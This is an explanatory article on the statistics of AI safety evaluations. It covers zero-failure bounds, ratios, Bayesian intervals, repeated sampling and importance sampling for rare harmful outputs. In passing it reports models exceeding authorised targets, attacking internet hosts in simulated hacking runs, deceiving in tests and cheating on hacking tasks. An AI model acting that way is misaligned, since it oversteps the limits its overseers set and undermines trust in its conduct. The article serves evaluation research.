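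OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, compared with 48% for Sol. How strong this result is depends on the number of attempts. An result of 0 in 50 would leave an upper bound of 6% on the true rate, while 0 in 5,000 would leave 0.06%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

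Upper bounds are a poor basis for comparing models. If a team enters 1% for a model with 0 failures in 300 trials and the observed 0.33% for a model with 1 in 300, the model with no failures will look three times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and also against combining several bounds. If a model has no failures in ten categories with 300 trials each, adding the ten bounds gives a total failure rate of up to 10%. The correct 95% bound on the total is 1%, because a total rate of 1% would produce no failures in any category only about one time in 20. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, make a similar argument and recommend using the whole range of plausible rates in later calculations instead of a deliberately cautious bound.

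Ratios have the opposite problem, since they can make an improvement look infinitely large. If failures fall from 6 in 300 to 0 in 300, the ratio of the baseline odds to the later odds is infinite. A common correction adds a small number to each count. Adding 0.5 gives a 13-fold fall in the odds and adding 1 gives a sevenfold fall, so the arbitrary choice of 0.5 rather than 1 nearly doubles the estimate. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios, Odds Ratios, and Rate Ratios*, a medical paper, lists two alternatives: reporting only the absolute difference, or using a Bayesian method.

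The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for two independent sets of results is easy to apply. A program draws a plausible failure rate for each round from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures and 1 + passes, divides the second rate by the first, and repeats this thousands of times. For 6 failures and then 0, the middle 95% of the ratios correspond to a fall in the failure rate of about 30% to more than 99%, so the rate has probably fallen, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

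### What the remedies cost

Harder prompts are the most direct remedy when a test's pass rate is too close to 100% to show improvement. They also reduce the number of generations needed to detect a change. If fine-tuning shifts the log-odds of passing by a small fixed amount, that number is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate. A test with a 99% pass rate therefore needs about 25 times as many generations as one with a 50% pass rate.

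Scores on the new prompts are not comparable with scores on the old ones. A team can link the two by running both tests on the same models for at least one release, as OpenAI did with the versions of HealthBench, but this doubles the work and shows only how the tests compare for those models. A harder test may also measure something different. Whether a model cheats on a nearly impossible hacking task may have little to do with how it behaves on an ordinary one. If the team builds the new prompts from the old model's failures, the test will also favour the new model.

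More generations keep the test the same and can uncover failures on prompts that seemed perfectly safe, including items like those that Cacioli excluded for being all right or all wrong. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five models, first with one greedy answer and then with 10,000 sampled answers per request. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

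| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy answers make the last four models look almost equally safe, while the sampled answers separate them clearly.

With so many answers, though, rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would record a harmful reply to 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. If the judge's error rate is about the same for every model and request, Olmo's result limits it to about one in 50,000. That would account for at most 18 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, so these errors can't explain most of the differences in the table. People would still need to check a sample of the flagged answers before treating a very low failure rate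 as accurate.

Importance sampling reduces the number of generations. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated failure rate = average of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

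If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It can also underestimate the failure rate if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of failure that the original is prone to.

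Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. Their method repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal representations. The choice of scale also matters when testing such methods. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of exactly zero has infinite error if the true rate is one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimates that stays finite at zero and lets researchers penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

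Fitting a statistical model takes less work than collecting new data but adds assumptions. A logistic model accounts for the smaller noise near 0 and 100%, but it also assumes that effects are constant on the log-odds scale. If one round has no failures, the estimated effect is infinite unless the team adds a prior. A beta-binomial model works with the failure rates directly and can represent a test in which most prompts almost never fail. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, it was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every test size, though the simulated data came from the same kind of model. Neither model can recover differences between prompts that have never produced a failure.

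Reporting both the rates and their ratio takes little extra work. OpenAI describes two of its deception results as ratios, with Sol failing 4 times as often as Astra in one test and 10 times as often in the other. A tenfold difference could be 50% against 5% or 0.5% against 0.05%, so readers need the rates as well. A team may emphasise whichever number is more impressive, but it can avoid this by choosing the main measure before running the test.

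The two scales can also differ greatly in precision. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack targets on the internet during simulated hacking challenges. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The difference between the two rates is 11.6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 2.9 points. Their ratio is 30, but its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 120 because the lower rate is based on only two runs with attacks.
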